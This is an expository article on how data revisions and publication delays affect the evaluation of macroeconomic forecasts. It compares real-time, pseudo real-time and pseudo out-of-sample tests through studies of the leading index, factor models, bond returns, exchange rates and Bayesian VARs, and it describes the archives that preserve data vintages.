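# Real-time and pseudo out-of-sample evaluation of macroeconomic forecasts: the effect of data revisions and missing observations

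## Vintages, revisions and the ways to test a forecast on the past

Economists usually judge a forecasting method by working out what it would have predicted on a run of past dates and comparing those predictions with what happened afterwards. But statistical agencies publish the figure for a month or quarter some weeks after the period ends, and then keep revising it, in some cases for decades. A test that uses data downloaded today therefore relies on numbers that no forecaster had at the time.

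Real-time evaluation avoids the problem by rebuilding, for each past date, the dataset that existed on that date. Pseudo out-of-sample evaluation takes less work. It cuts off today's dataset at successive past dates, so the model has no data on the period it must predict but has corrected figures for everything before it. *Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* (Croushore, 2008) traces interest in the difference to a 1955 paper by Gartaganis and Goldberger, who found that the gap between US gross national product and gross national income had different statistical properties before and after a 1954 revision of the accounts.

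### Why the figures arrive late and keep changing

For example, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, from surveys, tax records and other sources that arrive at different times. Central banks and businesses want a figure before all of these are in, so BEA publishes an early estimate and then corrects it. According to BEA's *Spotlight on GDP Estimates*, the advance estimate comes out about one month after the quarter ends, and the second and third estimates follow at one-month intervals. An annual update every fall revises recent years. About every five years, a comprehensive update, which economists usually call a benchmark revision, can change the whole history of a series.

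Each step brings in different source data. According to BEA (2015), about 45 percent of the advance estimate rests on early returns from monthly and quarterly surveys, which change as late respondents reply, and about another 14 percent rests on historical trends. By the third estimate, only 17 percent still rests on the first batch of survey returns. The annual updates add yearly source data and generally cover at least the five most recent years (BEA, 2023). Benchmark revisions draw on censuses that are too expensive to run more than once every five or ten years. They also bring in new definitions and new base years (the year whose prices are used to express output in constant money), and BEA carries these changes back as far as 1929.

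Seasonal adjustment also causes revisions. Agencies remove regular calendar patterns, such as the rise in shopping before Christmas, which they estimate from several years of data. Each new year of data therefore changes the adjusted figures for earlier years, even when nobody has found a mistake in them.

The revisions are substantial. According to BEA's 2023 figures, the average absolute revision to real GDP growth is 0.5 percentage point between the advance and second estimates and 0.6 point between the advance and third. Revisions to a single quarter can be much larger. In *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data* (2005), Croushore reports that BEA first published US output growth for the first quarter of 1977 as 5.2 percent at an annual rate. The rate was 9.6 percent in some of the data available in 1981 and 1982, and 4.9 percent by 2004. Consumer spending growth for the second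 quarter of 1973 first appeared as 0.8 percent. Nine years later it was minus 1.3 percent, and in December 2003 BEA revised it again, to minus 0.2 percent.

Revisions can change average growth over several years, as well as move growth from one quarter to the next. Average US output growth over some five-year periods was 0.6 percentage point a year higher in the 2001 version of the national accounts than in the 1995 version. Other series are revised less, and the seasonally unadjusted US consumer price index is not revised after publication.

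The release schedule itself can be disrupted. After the government shutdown of autumn 2025, BEA cancelled the advance estimate for the third quarter. An "initial" estimate on December 23 replaced the second estimate, and BEA (2025) announced an "updated" one for January 22, 2026 as the equivalent of the third. The first published figure therefore came twelve weeks after the quarter ended instead of about four, and it rested on fuller data than a first figure normally does. If a sample includes this quarter, an evaluator who scores every forecast against the first published figure is mixing two kinds of estimate.

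### Vintages and the data triangle

A vintage is the set of figures that was available on a given date. In notation that follows Croushore, y(t,v) is the value of a series for period t as it stood in vintage v. Here t is the period when the economic activity took place, and v is the date when somebody looked up the figure. A single series then becomes a table with one column for each vintage. The numbers below are invented and show quarterly growth in percent.

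| Period t | May vintage | August vintage | November vintage | February vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Quarter 2 | – | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Quarter 3 | – | – | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Quarter 4 | – | – | – | 2.2 |

Each column holds the data a researcher would have found on that date, and each row holds the successive values for one quarter. The bottom number in each column is the first release for its quarter, so the first releases (2.0, 1.0, 3.0, 2.2) run down the diagonal. A revision is a later value minus an earlier one, so the revision to quarter 1 between May and November is 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5 point. The right-hand column holds the latest-available data, which are the values a researcher would download today. People often call these "final", although the next benchmark revision may change them.

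A forecaster in August predicts growth in quarter 3 with a crude rule that growth will equal the average of the last two quarters. August is the forecast origin, the date on which the forecast is made. With the August vintage, the rule gives (2.4 + 1.0)/2 = 1.7. A researcher who applies the same rule to the February data, cut off after quarter 2, gets (1.5 + 1.2)/2 = 1.35. The published value used to score a forecast is its outcome, which here could be the first release of 3.0 or the later value of 2.6. The error is therefore 1.3 or 0.9 with the data available in August, and 1.65 or 1.25 with the revised data. The revised data make the rule look worse in this example, but the usual concern is that they will make a forecast look better than it was. This is look-ahead bias, the gain in measured accuracy that comes from information not available at the forecast origin.

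The common summary of many such errors is the root mean squared forecast error, or RMSFE. Let f(t,v) be the forecast for period t from vintage v, let w be the vintage that supplies the outcome, and let N be the number of forecasts. Then

$$\text{RMSFE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\big[y(t,w)-f(t,v)\big]^2}$$

Both v and w normally move forward with t. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so errors of 1 and 3 points give an RMSFE of about 2.24, although the average error is 2. Many papers instead report the mean squared error, which is the square of the RMSFE. A 19 percent cut in mean squared error is only a 10 percent cut in RMSFE, so percentage changes in the two measures are not interchangeable. Neither measure means much alone, so researchers compare it with the error of a simple benchmark, often an autoregression, which predicts a series using only its own past values.

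### Four designs

The weakest test is in-sample fit, which measures how closely an equation estimated on the whole history tracks that same history. The equation's coefficients already reflect the outcomes it "predicts", so a good fit may show only that the equation is flexible.

Pseudo out-of-sample evaluation removes that advantage. The researcher cuts the latest-available data at a past date, estimates the model on the earlier data, forecasts, then moves the cut forward one period and repeats. Stock and Watson's *Macroeconomic forecasting using diffusion indexes* is a well-known example, with 215 predictors and forecasts from 1970 through 1998. They called the setting "simulated real time" but used revised data.

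Cutting every series at the same date still gives the forecaster data that had not yet been published, because series come out with different delays. In mid-May, a forecaster may have share prices and a business survey for April, but industrial production only up to March and trade figures only up to February. This uneven end of the dataset is called the ragged edge. Pseudo real-time evaluation reproduces it by cutting each series according to its own publication delay, while keeping the revised values. The ragged edge matters most for a nowcast, an estimate of the current or just-ended period made before the official figure comes out, because a nowcast depends almost entirely on the last few months of data.

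Real-time evaluation uses only the data vintage that was available at each forecast origin. This automatically reproduces publication delays, because figures not yet published are missing from the vintage.

| Design | Data for estimating the model | Values at the forecast origin | Ragged edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-sample fit | Whole latest-available history, outcomes included | Revised | No |
| Pseudo out-of-sample | Latest-available data up to the cut | Revised | No |
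| Pseudo real-time | Latest-available data, each series cut by its delay | Revised | Yes |
| Real-time | The vintage of that date | As published then | Yes |

The table omits the outcome used to score the forecasts because researchers choose it separately from the test design. They can score forecasts from a strict real-time test against the first release, the third estimate or today's value.

### Five channels through which the results can differ

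Croushore gives three ways in which a revision changes a forecast. It changes the values that go into the model, it changes the estimated coefficients, and it may change the model itself, for example the number of past values that a statistical criterion selects. The simplest autoregression separates the first two. Suppose the forecast is a constant μ plus a coefficient φ times the last observed value, both estimated on the vintage in use. Moving from vintage v to a later vintage w changes the forecast by

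$$(\mu_w-\mu_v)+(\phi_w-\phi_v)\,y(t-1,w)+\phi_v\,\big[y(t-1,w)-y(t-1,v)\big]$$

The last term is the effect of revisions to the input values at the forecast origin. It is large when the model gives the latest figure a large weight and that figure is later revised substantially. The other two terms are the effect of revisions on the estimated coefficients. The coefficients often change slowly because they are estimated from many years of data, of which only the last few are still subject to routine revision, but a benchmark revision can change the whole history at once.

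Missing recent observations affect forecast evaluation separately from data revisions. A pseudo out-of-sample test can give the model figures that no agency had reported by the forecast date. A forecaster at the time would have had to start from older data or fill the gap with an estimate (imputation), and the error in that estimate would have passed into the forecast.

The measured error also depends on which figure is used as the outcome. In the invented table, scoring the same forecast against 2.6 instead of 3.0 changes the error by 0.4 point. How much this matters depends partly on why the figures are revised. A news revision reflects information that was not in the earlier release, so nobody could have predicted it from that release. A noise revision removes measurement error and is partly predictable from the earlier figure.

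Hindsight can also enter through the model's design, where it is harder to detect because it leaves no trace in the dataset. Whoever chose the variables, the transformations and the form of the model may have known how the test period turned out. Even in a strict real-time test that uses authentic 2007 data, a model designed in 2020 can benefit from its designer's knowledge that a financial crisis followed. The case that made economists take real-time testing seriously involved both old data and later design choices.

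### The leading index and the recession of 1973

From November 1968, the US Commerce Department published a composite index of leading indicators. It combined about a dozen monthly series that tend to turn before the economy does, including factory hours, new orders, building permits and share prices. Newspapers treated it as the government's chief forecasting tool, and charts of the index supported that reputation. *Why the Composite Index of Leading Indicators Doesn't Lead* (Koenig and Emery, 1993) reports that the index peaked an average of 8.2 months before the economy.

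The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates American recessions, puts the start of one in November 1973. Koenig and Emery compared several versions of the index for the year before it. In the April 1992 version, the index peaks in March 1973, eight months before the recession. In the version available in November 1973, it keeps climbing, and the only hints of trouble are one-month pauses in April and September. Croushore reproduces the index as the department printed it in September 1974, and even then, ten months into the recession, it is still rising fairly steadily.

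Part of the difference came from ordinary revisions to the component series, which Koenig and Emery consider a minor influence in most periods. Changes of method mattered more, and the department made important ones in 1969, 1975, 1979, 1982, 1983, 1987 and 1989. It described the 1975 change in the May issue of its *Business Conditions Digest*, two months after the recession had ended. The later chart therefore shows how a redesigned index would have behaved in 1973, when nobody was yet calculating it.

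Francis Diebold and Glenn Rudebusch, then at the Federal Reserve Board, turned this into a systematic test. They collected the monthly vintages of the published index for 1968 to 1988. The December 1968 vintage runs from January 1959 to October 1968, and each later vintage adds a month and may revise the earlier ones. In *Forecasting Output with the Composite Leading Index* (1991), they re-estimated their equations at each date on the index as it then stood and forecast industrial production. Compared with earlier studies, which had used in-sample errors or out-of-sample errors on revised data, they found "a substantial deterioration of forecasting performance". The revised index markedly improved forecasts of production, but the gain disappeared when they used the index as published at the time, and in many cases an autoregression on production alone did best.

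McGuckin and Ozyildirim (2003), in *Real-Time Tests of the Leading Economic Index*, give a sense of how much revisions matter. Working at the Conference Board, which took over the index in 1995, they reran the test for the same years, November 1968 to December 1988, but used a broader monthly measure of activity, the coincident index, as the target. They averaged the results over 36 models of its growth rate. Without the leading index, the mean squared error was 10.935 in their scaled units. Adding the revised index cut it by 37 percent, to 6.884, while adding the index as published at the time cut it by only 8 percent, to 10.106. The corresponding reductions in RMSFE were about 21 percent and 4 percent. Roughly four-fifths of the apparent reduction in mean squared error therefore came from using revisions that were not yet available.

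McGuckin and Ozyildirim reached a more favorable conclusion about the index than Diebold and Rudebusch, since the published index still helped in 29 of the 36 models. Heij, van Dijk and Groenen (2009), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting with Real-Time Data*, object that most models in this literature use explanatory values from within the months whose growth they predict. This overlap makes the errors too small, which weakens the favorable conclusion, but it does not by itself explain the gap between the revised index and the published one.

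The 1991 test also has a flaw that works against the index. Diebold and Rudebusch took the leading index from old vintages but took industrial production, both its past values and the outcomes, from the final vintage, which makes the test a hybrid by the definitions above. Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, warned that tests of this type can be heavily biased against the index, because the index data contain all their early measurement errors while the data for the competing series contain none. Heij and colleagues estimated their models on real-time data for both series and found that using the index lowered the mean squared error of industrial production forecasts by 10 to 15 percent over 1989–2009. They also changed the period and the method of selecting models, so their result does not overturn the one for 1968–1988, but it does make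 "no value in real time" too strong as a general verdict on the index. The finding that revised data exaggerated the index's value is better supported.

Researchers still dispute how much of the exaggeration came from hindsight in the index's design. The people who chose the components scored candidate series partly on how consistently those series had led past turning points. Marcellino (2005) argues in *Leading Indicators* that past performance often drove revisions of the index, though less so in the 1990s. McGuckin and Ozyildirim answer that most changes replaced discontinued or deteriorating series with better ones, but concede that the 1996 list of components removed two false signals from the record.

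Their own figures allow a rough check on that 1996 change. If hindsight had shaped the new list, its advantage should appear before 1996, in the years its designers could look back on. But with real-time data for 1989–1996, the old list cut the mean squared error by 16 percent and the new one by 17, a negligible difference. Over 1989–2002 the new list still cut it by about 12 percent, while the old one made forecasts slightly worse, so the advantage arose after the change. This suggests that hindsight did not shape the 1996 redesign, but the sample is short, the models are the overlapping ones just described, and the check does not cover 1975.

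A rival index, the experimental recession index that Stock and Watson had built for the National Bureau using data through the 1980s, did worse in its first genuine test, the recession of 1990. On November 1 of that year, more than three months after the economy had peaked, the Bureau was still reporting that the chances of a recession in 1990 "remain low".

Koenig and Emery also examined how an analyst should turn the Commerce Department's index into recession warnings. Each month they computed the probability that the index had entered a decline, and they issued a warning when it passed a threshold. One rule withdrew the warning as soon as the probability fell back, while the other kept it in force until a recession came or the index reached a new high. The first rule was clearly better on revised data, but the second appeared to be better on the data available at the time, although with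 a 90 percent threshold its warnings came an average of 3.2 months after the recession had begun. An analyst who had relied on the revised data would have misjudged the accuracy of both rules and picked the wrong one.

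## When the choice of design changes the result

The leading index was an unusual case because its compilers changed the components and the method as well as the figures. Most forecasting models use ordinary series such as output, prices and unemployment. Several economists have tested such models under both designs. In some comparisons the two designs give almost the same answer, but in others the best model under one design is close to the worst under the other.

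A central bank deciding how far to trust its inflation forecast needs an accurate estimate of the forecast's error, while an analyst choosing between two methods needs only to rank them correctly. If hindsight lowers every model's error by a tenth, a pseudo out-of-sample test understates the errors but still picks the right model. If hindsight helps one model more than another, the test can also pick the wrong model.

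### The case for the cheaper test

Revised data cover more years and more series than archived vintages. Stark and Croushore (2001), in *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, used an archive of US vintages that goes back to November 1965 but at the time covered only about 25 series. Ghysels, Horan and Moench (2012), in *Forecasting through the Rear-view Mirror*, needed a broader monthly panel but could use only 68 series starting in March 1982. A current download contains well over a hundred monthly US series, some of them starting in 1959. The longer sample includes more recessions, which helps because a model's record in one recession is weak evidence of how it will do in the next.

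A pseudo out-of-sample test is also easier to repeat, because anyone with the same file can rerun it. A real-time test needs a separate file for every forecast date and several decisions about each. In *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions*, Pfarrhofer (2020) had to seasonally adjust vintages, make series with different base years comparable, and allow for months in which the source issued no new data or revised twice.

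The choice between real-time and revised data also depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Someone who asks whether credit growth helps to predict inflation may want an answer that isn't affected by errors in early estimates of either. Revised data come closer to providing one. They also keep the result from depending on how well an agency measured output in 1975, which may matter little to a forecaster who will work with today's first releases.

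Stark and Croushore agree that modelers rarely think about revisions when they choose variables and lags. But they conclude instead that a sound specification should do well on any vintage, so it should also pass a real-time test. Few models have been tested this way. Clements (2014) observes that the vast majority of the evidence on factor models, which condense many series into a few averages, comes from fully revised data.

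### Output and inflation predicted from their own past

Later work on the leading index suggested that whether it helps in real time depends on the variable being forecast. According to Stark and Croushore, Robertson and Tallman tested the real-time index in 1998 with a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each of several series from the past values of all of them. The VAR forecast industrial production no better than an autoregression on production alone, but they found that the index might help forecast total output even in real time. Older studies disagreed about how much revisions matter. Cole reported in 1969 that preliminary data doubled the error of certain forecasts, while Trivellato and Rettore found much smaller effects in 1986.

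Stark and Croushore tested how data revisions affect very simple forecasts, which predicted quarterly US output growth from its last four values. They began in November 1965 and moved forward one quarter at a time to 1999, using first the data available at each date and then the August 1999 vintage. Over 135 one-quarter-ahead forecasts, scored against the August 1999 values, the RMSFE was 3.59 percentage points with real-time data and 3.62 with revised data. They had expected the revised data to give much smaller errors.

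That near-tie arises because differences between shorter periods offset each other. In 1970–1974, real-time data gave better forecasts than revised data, with an RMSFE of 4.39 against 4.86. In the second half of the 1970s, revised data did somewhat better. The 1970–1974 gap was smaller at longer horizons, with errors of 4.89 and 4.94 at four quarters ahead. Each five-year window holds only 20 forecasts, and Stark and Croushore had not yet established which of these differences were statistically significant. Still, published evaluations often covered about five years, so a researcher could easily have chosen a window in which the data vintage affected the result.

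For inflation, by contrast, revised data gave smaller errors than real-time data in every subperiod, whichever of three sets of outcomes Stark and Croushore used to score the forecasts. In one comparison over 1965–1999, the RMSFE for inflation was 1.35 with revised data and 1.73 in real time, while for output growth it was 3.63 and 3.61. Part of this gap for inflation could come from the scoring, because they scored the revised-data forecasts against August 1999 values and the real-time forecasts against the last vintage before each benchmark revision.

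Stark and Croushore attribute the contrast mainly to persistence. Inflation in one quarter resembles inflation in the previous quarter much more closely than output growth does, so the model gives more weight to recent inflation figures and any revisions to them. They measured the effect of revisions by holding the forecast date fixed and changing only the vintage. Forecasts of output growth for the fourth quarter of 1975 ranged from 4.89 to 10.68 percent across vintages covering the same span of data. Over the whole period, the range of output forecasts for a quarter across vintages averaged 0.62 of the range of published values for that quarter. The ratio for inflation was 0.88.

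Revisions also affected the number of lags chosen by statistical criteria, which balance closeness of fit against the number of terms. The Akaike criterion selected between one and five lags of output growth, and sometimes selected different numbers for real-time and revised data. The Schwarz criterion, which penalizes extra lags more heavily, was much less sensitive to the data vintage. Using it also reduced the two ratios to 0.48 for output and 0.75 for inflation, so favoring short models gives some protection against revisions.

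Even when revisions leave the ranking of models intact, a researcher can create a false ranking by evaluating one model on real-time data and another on revised data. In a hypothetical example from Stark and Croushore, a published autoregression with four lags, run in real time, had an RMSFE of 4.85 for output growth and 1.90 for inflation over 1975–1979. An analyst unknowingly fits the same autoregression to newly downloaded data, gets 4.36 and 1.53, and wrongly concludes that the new model is better. Comparing a new model's errors on revised data with those of a survey of professional forecasters has the same problem, because the forecasters made their predictions before the revisions. For this reason, among others, Stark and Croushore conclude that "the only safe way to evaluate forecasting models is with real-time data".

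### Large panels of predictors

A factor model is less sensitive than an autoregression to a large revision in any one figure. Its predictors, called factors, are weighted averages of dozens of series, so measurement errors that are unrelated across series tend to cancel out.

Bernanke and Boivin (2003), in *Monetary policy in a data-rich environment*, tested whether Stock and Watson's good results with factors depended on revised data. They used three panels: 78 US series in real-time form, the same 78 series as they stood in December 1998, and the revised panel of 215 series that Stock and Watson had used. From each panel they estimated three factors and forecast consumer price inflation, industrial production and unemployment for every month from January 1970 to December 1998. The table gives the mean squared error at 12 months ahead, divided by that of an autoregression, so a value below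 1 means the factors helped.

| Target | 78 series, real-time | Same 78 series, revised | 215 series, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer price inflation | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Industrial production | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Unemployment | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.55 |

Using revised instead of real-time data changed these ratios by only 0.02, and the effect was equally small at six months. The breadth of the panel mattered far more. This is an argument for testing on revised data, since a researcher who insists on archived vintages may have to leave out useful series on orders, housing starts and retail sales. However, Bernanke and Boivin had no real-time version of the 215-series panel, so their figures cannot show how much of its advantage a forecaster could have had at the time.

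Their comparison also covers only part of the difference between a full real-time test and an ordinary pseudo out-of-sample test. In both cases they took the past values of the target from real-time data, so revisions could affect the forecasts only through the factors. They gave both panels the same publication delays and scored every forecast against revised outcomes. Some of the 78 series, such as share prices and interest rates, are never revised. The result therefore supports only the claim that revisions to a broad panel do little to weaken the factors as predictors of the wider economy.

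German evidence on rankings is similar. Schumacher and Breitung (2008), in *Real-time forecasting of German GDP based on a large factor model*, built a factor model that handles both monthly and quarterly series and missing values at the end of the sample. Heinisch, in *Should Forecasters Use Real-Time Data to Evaluate Leading Indicator Models*, compared real-time and latest-available data for predicting GDP from German surveys, financial data, industrial production and orders. The type of data had minimal effect on the indicator models' relative performance, but it did affect the best way to combine them, because final data may understate the value of surveys. One likely reason is that revisions later improve the production and orders figures, while business surveys are close to final when first published.

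### Bond returns and exchange rates

Factors give a very different result when the target is a market price. Earlier studies had found that factors from revised macroeconomic data predict the returns on US Treasury notes, even after allowing for current bond yields. Ghysels and colleagues repeated the exercise with their 68 series. They extracted the main factor once from the revised data and once from the data available at the time, and used each to predict a note's excess return, which is how much more it earns over a year than a safe one-year investment. They trained the models on data from March 1982 to December 1994 and made forecasts from January 1995 to December 2006.

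For two-year notes, adding the revised factor to a model with yields cut the mean squared error by 13 percent, while adding the real-time factor cut it by 2 percent. For five-year notes, the reductions were 11 and 2 percent. In both cases, forecasts with the real-time factor were significantly worse than those with the revised factor, although the real-time factor still had some value.

Unlike most comparisons, Ghysels and colleagues also separated revisions from publication delays. In regressions on the whole sample, the part of the factor that came from publication delay had no predictive power when entered alone, while the part that came from revisions did. Revisions alone cut the out-of-sample error for two-year notes by 10 percent. Even revisions that agencies made more than a year after the first release cut it by 9 percent, although no investor could have used them because the one-year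 return was already complete.

Their algebra shows how this can happen. Let m be what investors expect, at the time of the forecast, the fully revised figure to be, and let e be the part of that figure they cannot foresee. Suppose the later return equals γm + ε, where ε is the unpredictable part of the return. A researcher who regresses returns on the revised figure, m + e, will in a large sample estimate

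$$\hat{\gamma}\;\rightarrow\;\gamma\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(m)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon,e)}{\mathrm{Var}(m)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The second term makes returns look predictable when they are not. If the economy is weaker than anyone knew, bond prices rise as the weakness becomes apparent, and agencies later revise the figures down. The revision and the return then move together, although nobody could have forecast either. The first term shrinks a genuine effect toward zero. Revised data can therefore make a predictor of market prices look better or worse than it is.

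This finding is hard to reconcile with Bernanke and Boivin's, since both groups used factors. Ghysels and colleagues note that the revisions in their panel are large, with an average variance 0.68 times that of the revised series, and that they partly move together, so averaging does not remove them. But a single common component explains only 9 percent of the variation in the revisions. The forecast target probably matters more. A revised factor can contain news that will move bond prices over the next year, and this news improves a bond forecast much more than a slightly more accurate measure of the economy improves an unemployment forecast.

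The journal version, *Forecasting through the Rearview Mirror* (2018), again finds that real-time data substantially reduce the predictive power of macroeconomic variables. More recently, Huang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Are bond returns predictable with real-time macro data?*, used a method that allows for nonlinear relationships and found significant predictive power in real-time data both in and out of sample. Real-time macroeconomic data can therefore be useful to bond investors, but it remains open how much revised data would overstate the new method's predictive power.

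With exchange rates the bias often runs the other way. The standard benchmark is a random walk, which forecasts no change, and economists have struggled to build models that beat it since the early 1980s. In 1995 Mark reported that a model based on money supplies and incomes could beat it at long horizons for the German mark and the Japanese yen. Faust, Rogers and Wright (2001), in *Exchange Rate Forecasting*, reran such models on dozens of vintages of an OECD database. They found the favorable result only in a two-year window of vintages around the one Mark happened to use. Data revisions eventually removed about a third of the model's improvement over the random walk.

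Yet their models consistently did better with original releases than with fully revised data. The first term of the formula may explain this. Traders set the exchange rate using the figures they have, so replacing those figures with later ones adds noise to the predictor. However, the models of Faust and colleagues still failed to beat the random walk in real time, according to the summary in *Real-Time Out-of-Sample Exchange Rate Predictability* (Ince and Molodtsova, 2013).

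Ince and Molodtsova extended the comparison to 16 currencies against the dollar, with data from 1973 to 2012. Some of their models used the Taylor rule, a formula in which a central bank sets interest rates according to inflation and the gap between actual and potential output. At one quarter ahead, these models beat the random walk for 8 currencies with real-time data and 6 with revised data. At 16 quarters, they beat it for 10 with either kind of data. Models based on relative price levels beat the random walk for only 1 currency at one quarter with either kind of data. At 16 quarters, they beat it for 13 with real-time data and 11 with revised data. A difference of two currencies is weak evidence, because all the rates share the dollar and a currency counted as a success for the Taylor rule if any of several versions worked. The direction of the difference agrees with Faust and colleagues.

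A test that uses unrevised data can also be unrealistic if it leaves out information that forecasters had. Exchange rates are not revised, but many studies forecast their monthly or quarterly average starting from the previous average, even though a forecaster could see yesterday's rate. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (Reserve Bank of Australia, 2025) shows that daily rates available in real time substantially improve such forecasts. It finds evidence of predictability for trade-weighted rates in up to half of the countries, but substantial spurious predictability for rates between pairs of currencies.

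### Twelve models in the United States and the euro area

These comparisons all measure how much the design changes the apparent value of one model or one set of predictors. Pfarrhofer instead examined, for two economies, whether the two designs would lead a researcher to choose the same model from a longer list.

The models are VARs that forecast inflation, a short-term interest rate and unemployment. The small model contains only those three series. The medium model adds share prices, industrial production and long-term interest rates, and the large model has 11 series, including oil prices and loans. Pfarrhofer ran each size with and without five factors from the remaining data, and with coefficients that either stay constant or drift over time, for a total of 12 specifications. All of them let the size of economic shocks vary and use a Bayesian method that pulls unimportant coefficients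 toward zero.

The US dataset has 99 monthly series starting in January 1980, in about 240 vintages starting in August 1999. The euro area dataset has 94 series starting in January 1999, and Pfarrhofer used only its vintages published after December 2003 so that the first models would have about five years of data. Both datasets end in January 2019. Pfarrhofer used the final vintage to run the pseudo out-of-sample test and to score both sets of forecasts. In the real-time test, each model estimated any missing values itself.

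The main score is the log predictive score. Each model produces a probability distribution for the outcome, and the score is the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the value that occurred, so a forecast that is confident and wrong loses heavily. Pfarrhofer added up the scores month by month, ranked the 12 models under each design and measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation,

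$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where C is the number of pairs of models that both designs put in the same order and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Twelve models form 66 pairs. If τ is 1, the designs agree on every pair. If it is 0, they disagree on 33 pairs, so the pseudo test is no better a guide to the real-time order than a coin toss. A negative value means that the order is more often reversed than preserved. The next table describes τ for the joint forecasts of all three variables.

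| Horizon | United States | Euro area |
|---|---|---|
| One month | Close to 1, especially after 2010; lower between the 2001 and 2007–2009 recessions and during the second | Around 0 during and between the 2008–2009 recession and the debt crisis; negative at times |
| One quarter | Near 0 during and just after the 2007–2009 recession, close to 1 after 2010 | High at first, negative after the debt crisis |
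| One year | Close to 1, with most disagreement between the two recessions | Close to 1 except for a brief early period |

Among 12 euro-area models, a small VAR with constant coefficients and no factors forecast best one month ahead in the pseudo out-of-sample test, but ranked second to last in real time. For most of the period, the best model in real time was a large one with factors and drifting coefficients.

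The high US correlations need careful interpretation. Because the scores accumulate, each new month has less influence on the ranking, which alone could make τ steadier after 2010. The joint score also hides disagreement about single variables. When Pfarrhofer ranked the US models by the absolute errors of their one-month point forecasts, the two designs showed almost no agreement for any of the three variables until the 2007–2009 recession. For the full distribution of unemployment, τ was still only about 0.3 at the end of the sample, so the designs ordered about a third of the model pairs differently. At one year ahead, by contrast, US point forecasts gave nearly identical rankings for all three variables. Agreement was less reliable in the euro area even at that horizon, since τ for the distribution of inflation turned negative after the recession of 2008–2009.

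At one month and one quarter ahead, all 12 US models and most euro-area models had larger errors in real time than in the pseudo test, which used revised data. In the euro area, this gap grew during the 2008–2009 recession, when the real-time version of one model kept predicting unemployment rates that were too low. Real-time forecasts also had wider ranges of uncertainty. At one year ahead, some models had smaller errors in real time than in the pseudo test.

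Pfarrhofer concludes that larger models with drifting coefficients are least affected by revisions and missing values. This fits the US results at one month and the euro-area results, where models with constant coefficients had the largest gaps at every horizon. But in the US results at one quarter, the smaller models with constant coefficients had the smallest gaps, and the models with both factors and drifting coefficients had large ones. A small gap also doesn't mean that a model forecasts well, because it can do equally badly under both designs.

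Pfarrhofer changed both revisions and missing values at once, so the comparison cannot show which caused the disagreement. Adding a pseudo real-time test, with revised values but realistic publication delays, would have separated the two effects.

Some evidence suggests that missing values played a large part. Interest rates are hardly revised, yet the US interest rate forecasts still differed between the designs, which Pfarrhofer attributes to missing values in the other series. After 1998, most of the variation across US vintages came from the estimates that filled the gaps, not from revisions. The euro-area data have longer and less regular delays, which would explain the lower correlations there, but the euro-area models also started with far less history, and short samples make rankings unstable under any design. Ranks also don't reflect how close the scores are, so some reversals may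 involve models that performed almost equally well.

### When the cheaper test is enough

A pseudo out-of-sample test is most defensible for choosing between models at a horizon of about a year, in a country with prompt statistics, over a long sample. Dropping the latest observations from each series to match its publication delay takes little work and removes one source of error. The test is a poor basis for estimating how large the errors will be in real-time use, or for comparing a model with forecasts published at the time. Where vintages exist for only part of the sample, a researcher can run both real-time and pseudo out-of-sample tests on those years and check whether they rank the models alike before relying on revised data for the rest.

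| Condition | Wider gap between the designs | Narrower gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable | Inflation measured by the output deflator | Output growth over a long sample | Stark and Croushore |
| Market prices | Bond returns predicted from macroeconomic data | Exchange rates at 16 quarters with Taylor rule models | Ghysels and colleagues; Ince and Molodtsova |
| Horizon | One month or one quarter | One year, with exceptions such as euro-area inflation | Pfarrhofer |
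| Country | Euro area, with long and uneven delays and a short history | United States | Pfarrhofer |
| Number of lags | More lags, chosen by the Akaike criterion | Fewer lags, chosen by the Schwarz criterion | Stark and Croushore |
| Type of model | VARs with constant coefficients in the euro area | Factor models of inflation, production and unemployment | Pfarrhofer; Bernanke and Boivin |
| Recessions | The 2007–2009 recession and its aftermath | US rankings after 2010 | Pfarrhofer |
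| Length of the test | Five years of quarterly forecasts | Three decades, for output growth | Stark and Croushore |

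## Rebuilding the data as they stood at each date

A real-time test requires the data as they stood at each forecast date. An agency's standard download normally holds only its newest estimates, so researchers must get earlier ones from an archive that saved them at the time or type them in from old publications. Several central banks and international bodies now run such archives, which differ in how far back they go and how they treat series whose definitions have changed.

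### The main archives

The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia runs the Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, describe how they built it. Each vintage held the data as they stood on the 15th day of the quarter's middle month, roughly when the professional forecasters Croushore and Stark wanted to study made their predictions. By 2001 the collecting had taken eight years, partly because the publications that announced revisions often did not give the date the new numbers had become available. Those dates were needed to keep, for example, a figure released on February 20 out of the February 15 vintage.

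The Philadelphia Fed now updates its *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* at the end of every month. *Changes to the Real-Time Data Set* lists 24 series on gross domestic income, the income-side counterpart of GDP, as added in March 2025. Four series on bank reserves and the monetary base stop in July 2013, when the Federal Reserve Board discontinued them.

In 2006 the St. Louis Fed launched ALFRED to preserve superseded values from FRED, its large public database of economic series. ALFRED stores each value with the first and last dates on which it was current, so a user can retrieve the data as they stood on any day, such as the date of a central bank meeting. For researchers who need a broad panel, the bank also posts FRED-MD, a ready-made file of monthly US series. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* offers one file per month, which saves much work but cannot reproduce the data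 on a chosen day. FRED-QD, the quarterly companion, has vintages only from May 2018.

For the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) saves a copy of its statistics at 3.30 p.m. on a working day before each monetary policy meeting. The ECB calls the resulting database experimental and warns that some early vintages may be of lower quality. It schedules updates to the database for January and July.

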